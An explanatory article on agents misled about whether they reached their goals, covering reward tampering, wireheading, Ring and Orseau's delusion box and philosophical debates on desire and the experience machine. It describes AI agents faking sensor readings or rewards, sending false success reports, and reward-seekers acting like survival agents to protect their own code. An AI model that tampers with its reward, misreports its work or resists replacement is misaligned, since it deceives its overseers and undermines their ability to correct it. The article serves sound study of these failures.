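# Agents That Can Be Deceived About Whether They Have Achieved Their Goals

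## What does it mean for an agent to be deceived about its own success?

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program that books flights. Many goals concern the world outside the agent, like delivering a parcel or keeping a room cold, and the agent knows that world only through evidence, which can mislead. An agent is deceived about its own success when misleading evidence, whatever its cause, leads it to believe it has reached a goal that it has not reached. Formal work on the problem dates from about 2011 and deals mostly with AI systems that might interfere with their own sensors or rewards. Philosophers have long asked a related question about people: whether someone who wrongly believes a wish has come true has gotten any of what they wished for. The problem also matters in practice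 because people now hand long tasks to AI agents and often have only the agent's report that the work is finished.

### States, observations and beliefs

Suppose a program runs a refrigerated room for storing food. It can switch the compressor on and off, reach the wall gauge with a robot arm, and send messages to the owner. Its goal is for the room to be cold, but it can't observe the temperature directly, only the gauge, which reads either "cold" or "warm". The gauge may be accurate, it may be broken, or someone, possibly the program itself, may have made it show a false reading.

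The state is how the world is at a given time, whether or not the agent can see it. In this example, it includes whether the room is cold and whether the gauge works. An observation is what the agent receives through its sensors, tools or messages. The agent's history is its actions and observations so far. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines agency using these same parts, and treats an observation as a "noisy and lossy function" of the state. The agent uses its history to form a belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Calling these probabilities a "belief" implies nothing about whether the program has a mind.

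Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) argue that an agent should track the probability of each state it might be in, not just a best guess, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. A lost agent may do better to ask for directions or read a map than to press on. In their example, a robot moves along a row of four cells, one of which holds the goal while the other three look identical. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of those three, and each move succeeds nine times in ten. After trying to move east twice without seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.736 to being in the easternmost cell. It sees exactly what it saw at the start, so this estimate depends on its history as well as its latest observation.

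A utility function assigns a number to outcomes, higher for better ones. For the cold store, let U be 1 if the room is cold and 0 if it is not. Actual utility is the value of U at the true state. The agent cannot look that up, so it works with an expectation, its estimated utility:

$$\text{estimated utility} = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{history}) \times U(s)$$

The agent's expected utility is the utility of each possible state multiplied by the probability the agent gives that state, summed over all states. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) uses much the same sum, taken over the hidden variables of a model that the agent has learned from its history. When only a single yes-or-no variable matters, Hibbard's sum has two terms, as in the cold store example. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies the idea to tasks with several stages, where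 agents cannot be sure which stage they have reached. It credits them with the expected reward, weighting each possible step from stage to stage by its probability.

An invented example shows how the agent's estimated utility can differ from its actual utility. Suppose the store is cold on 80 per cent of mornings, and the gauge sticks at "cold" on 5 per cent of mornings, whatever the temperature. Over 10,000 mornings, the store is cold on 8,000 and warm on 2,000, and the gauge wrongly reads "cold" on 100 of the warm ones. The agent therefore sees "cold" 8,100 times. If it knows these rates, its probability that the store is cold, given a "cold" reading, is 8,000 divided by 8,100, or about 0.99. Its estimated utility is also about 0.99, but on the 100 mornings with a false reading its actual utility is 0. The agent is deceived on those mornings even though it has made no error of reasoning.

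Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that an agent planning with such estimates seems able to earn its reward just by believing that things are going well. They reply that this does no harm if the agent's model of the world is correct, because its beliefs then match the true probabilities. In the cold store, the estimate of 0.99 does match the average actual utility over the 8,100 mornings, but the agent can still be deceived on a particular morning. If the model is wrong, the estimate no longer matches even the average. An agent that assumes the gauge never sticks will estimate its utility at 1 after every "cold" reading, and further readings from the same stuck gauge will never correct it.

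### What the goal is about

So far the goal has been about the state of the room, but an agent can also care about other things. The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what their utility functions take as input. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about the environment. A "virtual reality bot", which wants a perfect simulated world around it, cares about its observations. So do people who would enter the experience machine, a philosopher's imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions. A "happiness bot" cares about its own internal state.

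The cold-store program could have any of these three kinds of goal. With an observation-based utility function, it succeeds when the gauge reads "cold". Maximising reward is also an observation-based goal, since a reward is a signal that the agent receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A designer can build the program to maximise the number it receives or to bring about winning positions on the board.

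If the program's utility function is defined over its beliefs, it succeeds when it is confident that the store is cold, whatever made it confident. Economists call the human version belief-based utility, which *Thoughts and Players*, by Molnar and Loewenstein, defines as utility that comes directly from holding beliefs, accurate or not. A store manager who sleeps better because they think the food is safe will sleep just as well if that belief comes from a stuck gauge.

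With a state-based utility function, only the temperature of the room counts. Hibbard's own illustration is domestic. The dogs are out of sight; Hibbard is confident that they are in the kitchen and, hearing nothing, supposes that they are resting, and so judges them reasonably happy. The judgement rests on a mental model, and the thing judged is the dogs. (Dogs that had slipped out of the back door would be just as quiet.)

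Now take one of the bad mornings, when the gauge reads "cold" and the store is warm:

| Utility defined over | Condition for success | Utility that morning | Success by the agent's own standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | The gauge reads "cold" | 1 | Yes |
| Beliefs | The agent is at least 95 per cent sure that the store is cold | 1 | Yes |
| States | The store is cold | Actual 0, estimated 0.99 | No, though the agent believes so |

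The lower two rows are easy to confuse because the agent computes both the belief-based score and the state-based estimate from its probabilities. *Belief-Based Utility* (2018), a set of economics lecture slides, distinguishes the two by describing expected utility as "beliefs over utility, not utility over beliefs". The state-based agent's 0.99 is an estimate of the room's condition, so it can be wrong. The belief-based agent's 1 is the score itself, not an estimate, so being mistaken about the room doesn't affect that agent's success. The same is true of the agent that only wants the gauge to read "cold". Of the three, only the state-based agent is deceived about whether it has succeeded.

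The owner, meanwhile, wants cold food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes intended reward, which tracks the task the designer had in mind, from observed reward, which the agent receives. On a bad morning, the observation-based program gets all the observed reward it could and none of the intended reward. Whether that counts as success depends on whether we judge by the program's goal or the owner's.

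### Achieved, believed, reported

The owner is usually somewhere else and relies on a message from the program. Sending that message is another action, and the definitions above don't require its content to match the room's temperature or the program's belief about it. So what the agent achieved, what it believes it achieved, and what it reports are separate facts, and any two can agree while the third differs.

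- The gauge sticks at "cold" in a warm store. The program believes the reading and reports that the store is cold. Belief and report agree, and both are wrong.
- The store is warm, the gauge reads "warm", and the program believes it. It reports that the store is cold. Belief and fact agree, and the report is false. Here the program is not deceived, though the owner may be.
- The store is cold but the gauge has stuck at "warm". The program believes that it has failed and reports success regardless. The report is true, by luck, and contradicts the belief behind it.

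The owner receives the same message in each of these cases, and would receive it on an ordinary morning when everything works.

A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows that it is not. The stuck gauge and the lie about a warm room both result in false successes, so a false success alone is little evidence of what the agent believed. An overclaim is a claim to have done work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, for example when the program reports checking the gauge at six but its log contains no reading at that time. The store may still be cold when this happens. Someone has to check the room to find a false success, but can find an overclaim by reading the log.

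### Three sources of deception

A false belief about success can come from the agent itself, from a fault, or from another agent.

The program could use its robot arm to rewire the gauge. Choosing to falsify one's own observations is called self-delusion. Its best-known model is Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. The related term wireheading comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. For AI systems, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of pursuing what the reward was meant to encourage.

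Tampering with a gauge does not imply a false belief about what it measures. A program that has rewired its temperature gauge to read "cold", and still has a record of doing so, has no reason to treat the next "cold" reading as evidence about the room. To deceive itself fully, it must also lose that record or misjudge the effect of the rewiring. People seem to manage this. Molnar and Loewenstein remark that changing reality often takes effort and other people's cooperation, while changing one's beliefs is, at least in principle, "trivially easy".

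A fault can mislead an agent about its success without any motive behind it. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a harmless goal, but its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. Sometimes the agent exploits the fault. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

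The other agent might be a refrigeration contractor who gets paid for every morning the gauge reads "cold". In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) class this kind of interference as the adversarial variety of Goodhart's law, in which other agents intelligently manipulate a measure. The law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once someone uses it as a target. A gauge that sticks at random misleads at a rate the program can learn from experience, but a contractor can choose which mornings to interfere and can behave well for as long as anyone is checking.

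Everitt and Hutter wrote their notation for self-delusion, but it suits all three sources. A judge who sees the true state issues an "inner" reward, which passes through a delusion function before it reaches the agent. If the sensor works, the function returns the inner reward unchanged. If the chess program's sensor registers a win every time, the function returns 1 whatever happened on the board, whether someone set the sensor that way or it broke on its own.

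What makes a reading false is not always obvious. Suppose the program packs ice around the gauge. The gauge then correctly measures the air next to it, but the room is warm. Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* raises the same difficulty with a weather-controlling AI that is given the task of increasing air pressure. The AI might put domes over the barometers and raise the pressure only inside them. For Everitt and colleagues, the fault lies in the relation between the observation and the features of the state that matter to the task. This relation can change harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head and sees something else. Tampering means pushing the relation outside the range the designer intended, and packing ice around the gauge does this even though the gauge is working.

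### Why a hidden goal is always open to deception

An agent is unlikely to be wrong about a goal that concerns the gauge's present reading, because it has the reading. It can be wrong about a goal that concerns the room itself if a cold room and a warm room could both produce the same history. The agent's belief, its estimated utility and its verdict on whether it has finished depend only on that history, so they are the same in both rooms, although the actual utility is 1 in one and 0 in the other. A verdict of "cold" or "warm" is therefore wrong in one of the rooms, and a utility estimate between 0 and 1 is wrong in both. More computing power does not help because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a belief state holds only what the agent can infer from its earlier actions and observations.

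Better evidence makes such a coincidence rarer. A second gauge would catch many mornings when the first one sticks, and a thermometer in the meat would catch more. But each instrument sends its reading through some physical channel, and a fault or a determined contractor can interfere with that channel too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent is part of the environment it acts on, with no well-defined input and output channels separating the two. Its sensors are objects in the world like any others. The probability of error therefore never quite reaches zero, though error can still be unlikely (in the numbers above, 80 "cold" readings in 81 are true).

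The problem is harder for an agent that must also learn from observation what its goal is. Suppose the owner sends a message of approval whenever the store is cold, and the program must work out why. It may conclude that its goal is to keep the store cold, or that its goal is to have the message sent. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealised agent in this position can never tell which is correct, because no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the message was itself what satisfied the owner. Such an agent could be right about the temperature of the room and still be wrong about whether cooling it was the goal.

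## Has a deceived agent got what it wanted?

Anyone who can read an agent's utility function can see what its goal is about. People have no utility function to read, and philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. If a desire is for a state of the world, someone who wrongly believes it has been fulfilled has not got what they wanted, but if it is for relief from wanting, they may have got all of it.

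Whether a deceived person got what he wanted is a separate question from whether he is worse off. One can consistently hold that a man failed to get what he wanted and that the failure did him no harm. Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein disagreed about what a desire is for, while most of the later work, including all the surveys, is about what is good for a person.

### Russell on restlessness

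Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, starts with hungry animals, because we can observe their behaviour but not their minds. A hungry animal is restless. It goes where it has often found food, sniffs and peers about, hurries to the food once it is close, eats, and then perhaps lies down to sleep. Russell calls this series of movements a behaviour-cycle. It tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of quiet, and the animal "desires" that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts. The animal need not have any idea of food. Russell thinks desire is fundamentally a push away from discomfort and only seems to be a pull towards an imagined end.

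Russell thought the same definitions fit people. He called a desire conscious when it comes with a true belief about what will bring quiet. Since only experience can show what makes a discomfort stop, people can be wrong about their own desires. In one of his examples, a jilted lover is too vain and too civilised to admit to wanting revenge, and concludes that they want to travel round the world. The trip disappoints them. Then they hear that the person who jilted them has been jilted too, and they suddenly find the tropical islands delightful.

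Russell thinks self-deception works in a similar way. People want many things they cannot bring about, such as universal admiration, and believing they have them gives them a considerable part of the satisfaction. Russell calls this a desire for beliefs, as opposed to a desire for facts. It is very powerful, but satisfying it never completely removes the original discomfort, so a deceived person gets part of what they wanted.

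That last point is a claim about human psychology and does not follow from Russell's definition. If a false belief did quiet someone completely, then by his definition the belief would be what they had desired. By the same test, a cold-store program that stops work whenever its gauge reads "cold" would desire the reading.

### The punch in the stomach

*Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (Baumann 2020) discusses Wittgenstein's best-known objection to this kind of theory. Suppose a man wants to eat an apple, but someone punches him in the stomach and he loses his appetite. The punch ended his restlessness, so on Russell's account the punch was what he wanted. Wittgenstein thought this absurd, because a wish for an apple already specifies what would fulfil it, just as a statement specifies what would make it true, even if no apple ever comes. We can therefore know what the man wished for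 without waiting to see what ends his restlessness.

Russell should perhaps have anticipated this argument. Before adopting his theory of desire, he had used essentially the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge, as Griffin (2015) notes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Griffin considers several reasons Russell might have thought the argument didn't apply to the new theory and finds that none works.

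One defence is that the punch interrupts the cycle rather than completing it. Baumann objects that this is circular, because we can't tell an accident from a completion unless we already know which cycle was under way, and the cycle was supposed to explain what the desire was for. Russell does define "accident" separately, as physical laws moving the body mechanically, most clearly when an animal falls off a cliff, but a punch that removes an appetite does more than move the body.

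Baumann thinks another repair may succeed. On this view, satisfaction requires pleasure or relief, which the mere end of a desire does not, and that feeling must come from something the person did because of their discomfort. The punch ends the desire without bringing pleasure or relief. A happiness drug secretly put in a man's coffee gives him real pleasure, but not through anything he did because of his discomfort. Baumann therefore separates the end of a desire from its satisfaction, and both from its fulfilment, in which the desired thing actually comes about. Wittgenstein illustrates the difference between satisfaction and fulfilment with a person who wished for an apple but was satisfied by a pear.

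| What happens to a person who wants an apple | Does the desire end? | Do they feel satisfied? | Do they get an apple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They eat an apple and enjoy it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A punch takes away their appetite | Yes | No | No |
| They knowingly settle for a pear | Yes | Yes | No |
| They eat pear purée, believing it is apple | Yes | Yes | No |
| They eat an apple and go on craving one | No | No | Yes |

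Baumann's repair handles the punch case but not deception. The person with the purée went looking for food because they were hungry, found some and enjoyed it, so their relief meets both conditions. Only the last column shows that anything went wrong. The person who settles for a pear has the same entries, but knows about the substitution. To say that the deceived person didn't get what they wanted, we need Wittgenstein's idea that the desire was for an apple from the start.

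Baumann keeps part of Russell's theory. It sounds paradoxical to say "I want to eat an apple, but it won't satisfy me in any way". Baumann concludes that a rational person who believes they want something also believes that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. This would explain why people treat a feeling of satisfaction as a sign that they have got what they wanted, although the sign can be wrong.

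### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks a similar question about whole lives. He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you desire. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose your life's experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

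Nozick argues that if only our experiences mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that supplied better ones. He expects most people to see a reason to refuse, and concludes that something else matters to us too. He suggests that we want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. The argument is aimed at hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and at any other theory on which a person's well-being depends only on their mental states.

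The machine also illustrates the disagreement about desire. Someone in the tank who wanted to write a great novel has not got what they wanted, however proud they feel, unless all they ever wanted was the experience of writing one.

Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) describes a deception that requires no technology. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is a success. None of this is true. His wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours only pretended to respect him because he gave to charity. His business partner has been embezzling money, and the company will soon go bankrupt. If only mental states count, this man's life went as well as that of a man whose life felt exactly the same but whose beliefs were true. Most readers find this hard to accept.

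Kagan's case avoids some of the distractions in Nozick's. The businessman never chooses to be deceived, so worries about abandoning his family or trusting an untested machine don't arise. But the reader knows about the deception, and may be imagining how the businessman would have felt if he had found out.

Hedonists can reply that the businessman never felt the pain of discovery, so that pain cannot have made his life worse for him. They can also grant that his family and partner behaved badly, and that nobody would want such a life for a friend, without conceding that he was worse off. Kagan is sympathetic to part of this reply. He suggests that the man's life may have gone badly even though the man himself was well off, because a benefit to a person must make some difference to their body or mind.

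Other hedonists give up the idea that only inner states count. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, cites Fred Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, on which pleasure is worth more when the thing a person takes pleasure in is real. On this view, the businessman's happiness was worth less than his counterpart's.

### Successes nobody hears about

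According to desire theories of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. These theories easily explain what was wrong with the businessman's life, since he wanted love and respect and got neither. But if believing that a desire has been satisfied adds nothing to a person's well-being, a satisfied desire should count in full even when the person never learns of it.

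In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you come to want very much that they recover. You never meet or hear of them again, but years later they are cured. On the simplest desire theory, this makes your own life go better because your desire has been fulfilled. Parfit found this implausible and discussed a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you, but a novelist who wanted lasting readers would still benefit from a revival of interest that they never heard about.

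People's intuitions about such cases are unstable. In Weijers's experience, people without training in philosophy answer confidently when asked whether an event can affect how well their life goes if they never experience its effects. They often contradict themselves when next asked about an insult behind their back.

This is a problem for desire theories of well-being, but not for Wittgenstein's account of desire. The wish for the stranger's recovery came true, whether or not that was good for the person who wished it.

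### De Brigard's reversed machine

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's offer because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are even without a good reason, more than concern for reality. Plugging in means leaving the life they know. For *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he therefore reversed the choice and asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the story, as *The Chronicle of Higher Education* summarises it, a visitor explains that there has been a mistake and your entire life so far has been a computer program. You can unplug or go back.

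De Brigard put this to 72 undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, in three groups of 24. The first group was told nothing about their life outside, and 54 per cent chose reality. The second was told that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 13 per cent chose reality. The third was told that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose reality. If people valued reality for its own sake as strongly as Nozick supposed, far more should have chosen it, at least in the Monaco group. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual.

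The groups were very small. The difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and the first result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. When De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Still, Basil Smith found something similar in 2011, when he put a comparable case to a more varied sample in two countries and 71 per cent chose to stay.

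Smith also offered a different explanation, which does not require any bias. People have a good reason to stay in the machine, because leaving would mean losing every friend and relative and starting again. Smith doubted that surveys could settle the matter, because people filling in a form cannot put themselves in the state of mind of someone facing such a choice.

### What later surveys found

Another weakness of De Brigard's design is that it makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias now favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Respondents were asked which life would be better for Boris from now on, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Only 13 of the 79 students who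 read Nozick's original story chose it.

Status quo bias seems to explain only part of this gap. In the slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers puts the total difference at 40 percentage points and attributes 16 of them to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the Boris story is a poor test of hedonism because the machine offers so much more pleasure. Someone could think reality is good for us in itself and still choose the machine when real life is much less enjoyable. De Brigard's results fit that view, since far more students chose the machine when real life meant prison than when it meant Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three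 said Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's result is strong evidence that most people give reality some weight. It cannot show how much, because even a slight preference decides the choice when everything else is equal.

Weijers's 2018 surveys suggest that much of the reluctance to plug in comes from existing relationships. Offered a permanent place in a machine with far more enjoyable experiences, 42 per cent of 140 respondents thought they should accept. In a second version, the respondent's family and friends had all already moved into their own machines, and 68 per cent of 101 respondents thought they should accept. This is a problem for Nozick if "reality" means the physical world outside the tank, but it gives hedonists little support. Both versions promised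 convincing and improved copies of the respondent's favourite people, so anyone who refused for the sake of the originals cared about more than the experience of being with them.

People's choices also depend on how the experiences are delivered. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less disruptive alternatives. Only 29 per cent of their respondents would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's choices. The surveys show that refusing Nozick's machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once assumed. But they provide little positive evidence for hedonism, since most people choose reality when doing so would not make them less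 happy.

### Verdicts on the contented businessman

None of these surveys asked whether a person in the machine has got what they wanted. Kagan's example of a businessman raises that question. On the last evening of his life, the businessman feels that he has everything he ever wished for.

On Russell's account, a man who wrongly believes his family loves him has got what he wanted if he is completely content, because the object of a desire is whatever ends the restlessness. Russell would expect some unease to remain, in which case the man has got only part of what he wanted. On Wittgenstein's account, the man wanted his family to love him and they did not, so his desire is unfulfilled however he feels. In Baumann's terms, the desire is satisfied but not fulfilled.

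A hedonist can agree that the man did not get what he wanted but still hold that he was well off. Feldman's version of hedonism would give less weight to his pleasure in things that were not real. On a standard desire theory, he was badly off in the respects he cared about most. Chris Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) defends a version of desire theory on which a person benefits when they desire something and believe they have it. On that theory, the businessman did as well as a man whose family really loved him.

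On the narrower question of what the businessman wanted, Wittgenstein's account is more convincing. Suppose he had learned the truth an hour before he died. He would have said that his family had never loved him, and that he had been wrong to think he had what he wanted. If contentment had been what he wanted, he would have had to say that he did have it until then.

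## When would an agent choose to deceive itself?

Kagan's businessman had no choice about being deceived by other people, but an agent that controls its own evidence can choose whether to deceive itself. The cold-store program can run the compressor until the gauge reads "cold", or it can leave the compressor off and use its robot arm to make the gauge read "cold". In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent and concluded that three of them would falsify their own observations.

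### How the agents plan

All four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a prior probability that is higher for shorter programs, and rules out those that its history contradicts. No real computer could run it, but Ring and Orseau use such agents because they are studying theoretical limits, and only an agent with unlimited computing power is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

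At time t, after a history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest value, where values come from two equations:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The first equation gives the value of an action. For each observation o that might follow, the agent multiplies the value of the resulting history by the observation's probability ρ, then adds up the results. The second equation gives the value of a history, which is its utility u(h) plus the value of the best action available from there. The weight w sets how much each future moment counts, depending on how far away it is. Each equation uses the other, so the agent in effect looks ahead through every possible future, assuming it will keep choosing the best action.

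Suppose the cold-store program gets a utility of 1 for each "cold" reading, looks ten readings ahead and weights them equally. If running the compressor produces "cold" 80 per cent of the time, that plan has an expected utility of 8, while reliably faking the reading has an expected utility of 10. The room's temperature affects the calculation only through the readings it is likely to produce.

### The delusion box

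Ring and Orseau divide the world outside the agent into an inner environment, which would contain the cold store, and the delusion box, which sits between that environment and the agent. Each action then has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle \qquad\qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The first part of the action, $d_t$, is a program that the agent writes for the box. The second part, $a^e_t$, is what the agent does in the inner environment, such as switching on the compressor. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output, $o_t$. The box starts as the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. To delude itself, the cold-store program would instruct the box to output "cold" whatever comes in.

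At first, the agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident that a box exists as their arguments require. They also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box.

The four agents plan in the same way and differ only in their utilities and weights:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weighting of future steps |
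|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | Equal, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | Equal, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior probability of all environments that still fit its history | Only one step counts, a fixed distance ahead |

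### The reward-seeker's threshold

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. It will do this once it is sure enough that the box exists.

Let p be the agent's probability that there is a box, and r its expected reward if there is one and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box earns 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't, so the attempt is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone earns r if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't, which is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box when

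$$p > pr + (1 - p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The threshold rises from 2/3 when r is 0.5 to about 0.91 when r is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain and more to lose. At a probability of 0.8, the agent with r = 0.5 will use the box, since trying it is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.6. For the agent with r = 0.9, honest work could be worth as much as 0.92, so the inequality doesn't determine which it will choose.

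Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, because the derivation assumes the worst case for the box and the best case for honest work. If honest work earned r with or without the box, and a failed attempt earned nothing, the agent would switch to the box as soon as p exceeded r. The threshold would then fall from 0.67 to 0.5 for the first agent but barely change for the second.

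This agent falsifies its reward without having to believe anything false. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, including evidence that the store is warm. Ring and Orseau write that, from its own perspective, the agent "is just doing its job". They compare its behaviour to drug use, but point out that, unlike a human user, it can still reason and learn about the world.

### Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers

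One might expect an agent with a goal to resist the box, but Ring and Orseau define the goal entirely in terms of observations. The agent succeeds when it has seen the right sequence, whatever produced it. Because each step of delay halves the value of success, the agent wants the shortest route. If the shortest satisfying sequence takes n steps to fake and honest success takes l steps, the agent will use the box once

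$$p > 2^{\,n - l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see three "cold" readings in a row, and cooling the store until the gauge shows them takes ten steps. The threshold is then 2 to the power of −7, or 1 in 128, so an agent this impatient will gamble on the box even if the chance that it exists is only 1 in 100.

The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for correctly predicting its next observation. In a complex environment, it makes many errors before it learns the pattern, and it makes more of them when the true environment has a lower prior probability. But many possible environments contain a delusion box, and their combined prior probability is higher than that of the true environment alone. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn exactly which environment it is in. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to output something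 predictable, such as an endless series of "cold" readings, and makes no further errors.

Both agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the room. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to human self-deception than the reward-seeker's behaviour is. But each agent has a record of the program it sent to the box, so it has only stopped finding out whether the store is cold.

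### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility rises as the total prior probability of the remaining environments falls. It learns most from observations it could not have predicted, which makes it nearly the opposite of the prediction-seeker.

A knowledge-seeking agent learns very little from the output of its own box program. Suppose that all environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 0.1 and the true environment has 0.001. If the agent observes only its program's output, it can rule out the environments without a box, but every environment with a box would produce the same output, so its utility cannot rise above −0.1. If it observes the inner environment, it can also rule out the false environments that have a box, and its utility can approach −0.001. Ring and Orseau conclude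 that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, though their argument allows for occasional use.

However, Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent's abstention may depend on box programs being unable to generate random observations. If they could, the box's output would be as unpredictable as anything in the world, and an agent that seeks unpredictable observations might choose to watch random noise. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes the same weakness outside the box. In an environment with real randomness, noise distracts this kind of agent from working out which environment it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, revised the agent so that it does not count noise as information. The revised agent places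 no value on a stream of coin tosses, because the tosses don't help it identify the true environment.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But a knowledge-seeker would keep food cold only to learn something from doing so. To keep agents with other goals from deceiving themselves, Hibbard proposed defining utility over a learned model of the environment.

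### Mortal agents and survival

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can destroy them. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

Their main result is that the reward-seeker has the same best actions as the survival agent. They argue for this in a simplified case where only two programs can run in the agent's place. One is the original, and the other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original is running, it programs the box to output a reward of 1, and it still receives information about the true reward through another part of its observation. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the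 original code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Since both agents also weight the future in the same way, their best actions are the same.

A cold-store program in this position would have a reason to keep the room cold only if a warm room might lead the owner to replace the program. It could also become very cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it will never try that action again, so it would never learn if the action had become safe.

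Survival is harder for the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, which cannot see threats while watching fake observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, which it needs to investigate anything. But keeping its code intact gains it nothing unless it also learns, so it does not act only to survive.

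Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The survival result applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. They consider it reasonable to assume a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but do not prove it.

The result also depends on the range of rewards the designer chooses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that, for an agent of this type, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 will try to avoid death, but the same agent will seek it if the rewards are shifted to run from −1 to 0. The best reward a delusion box could supply would then be 0, the same as death, so the box would give the agent no reason to stay alive.

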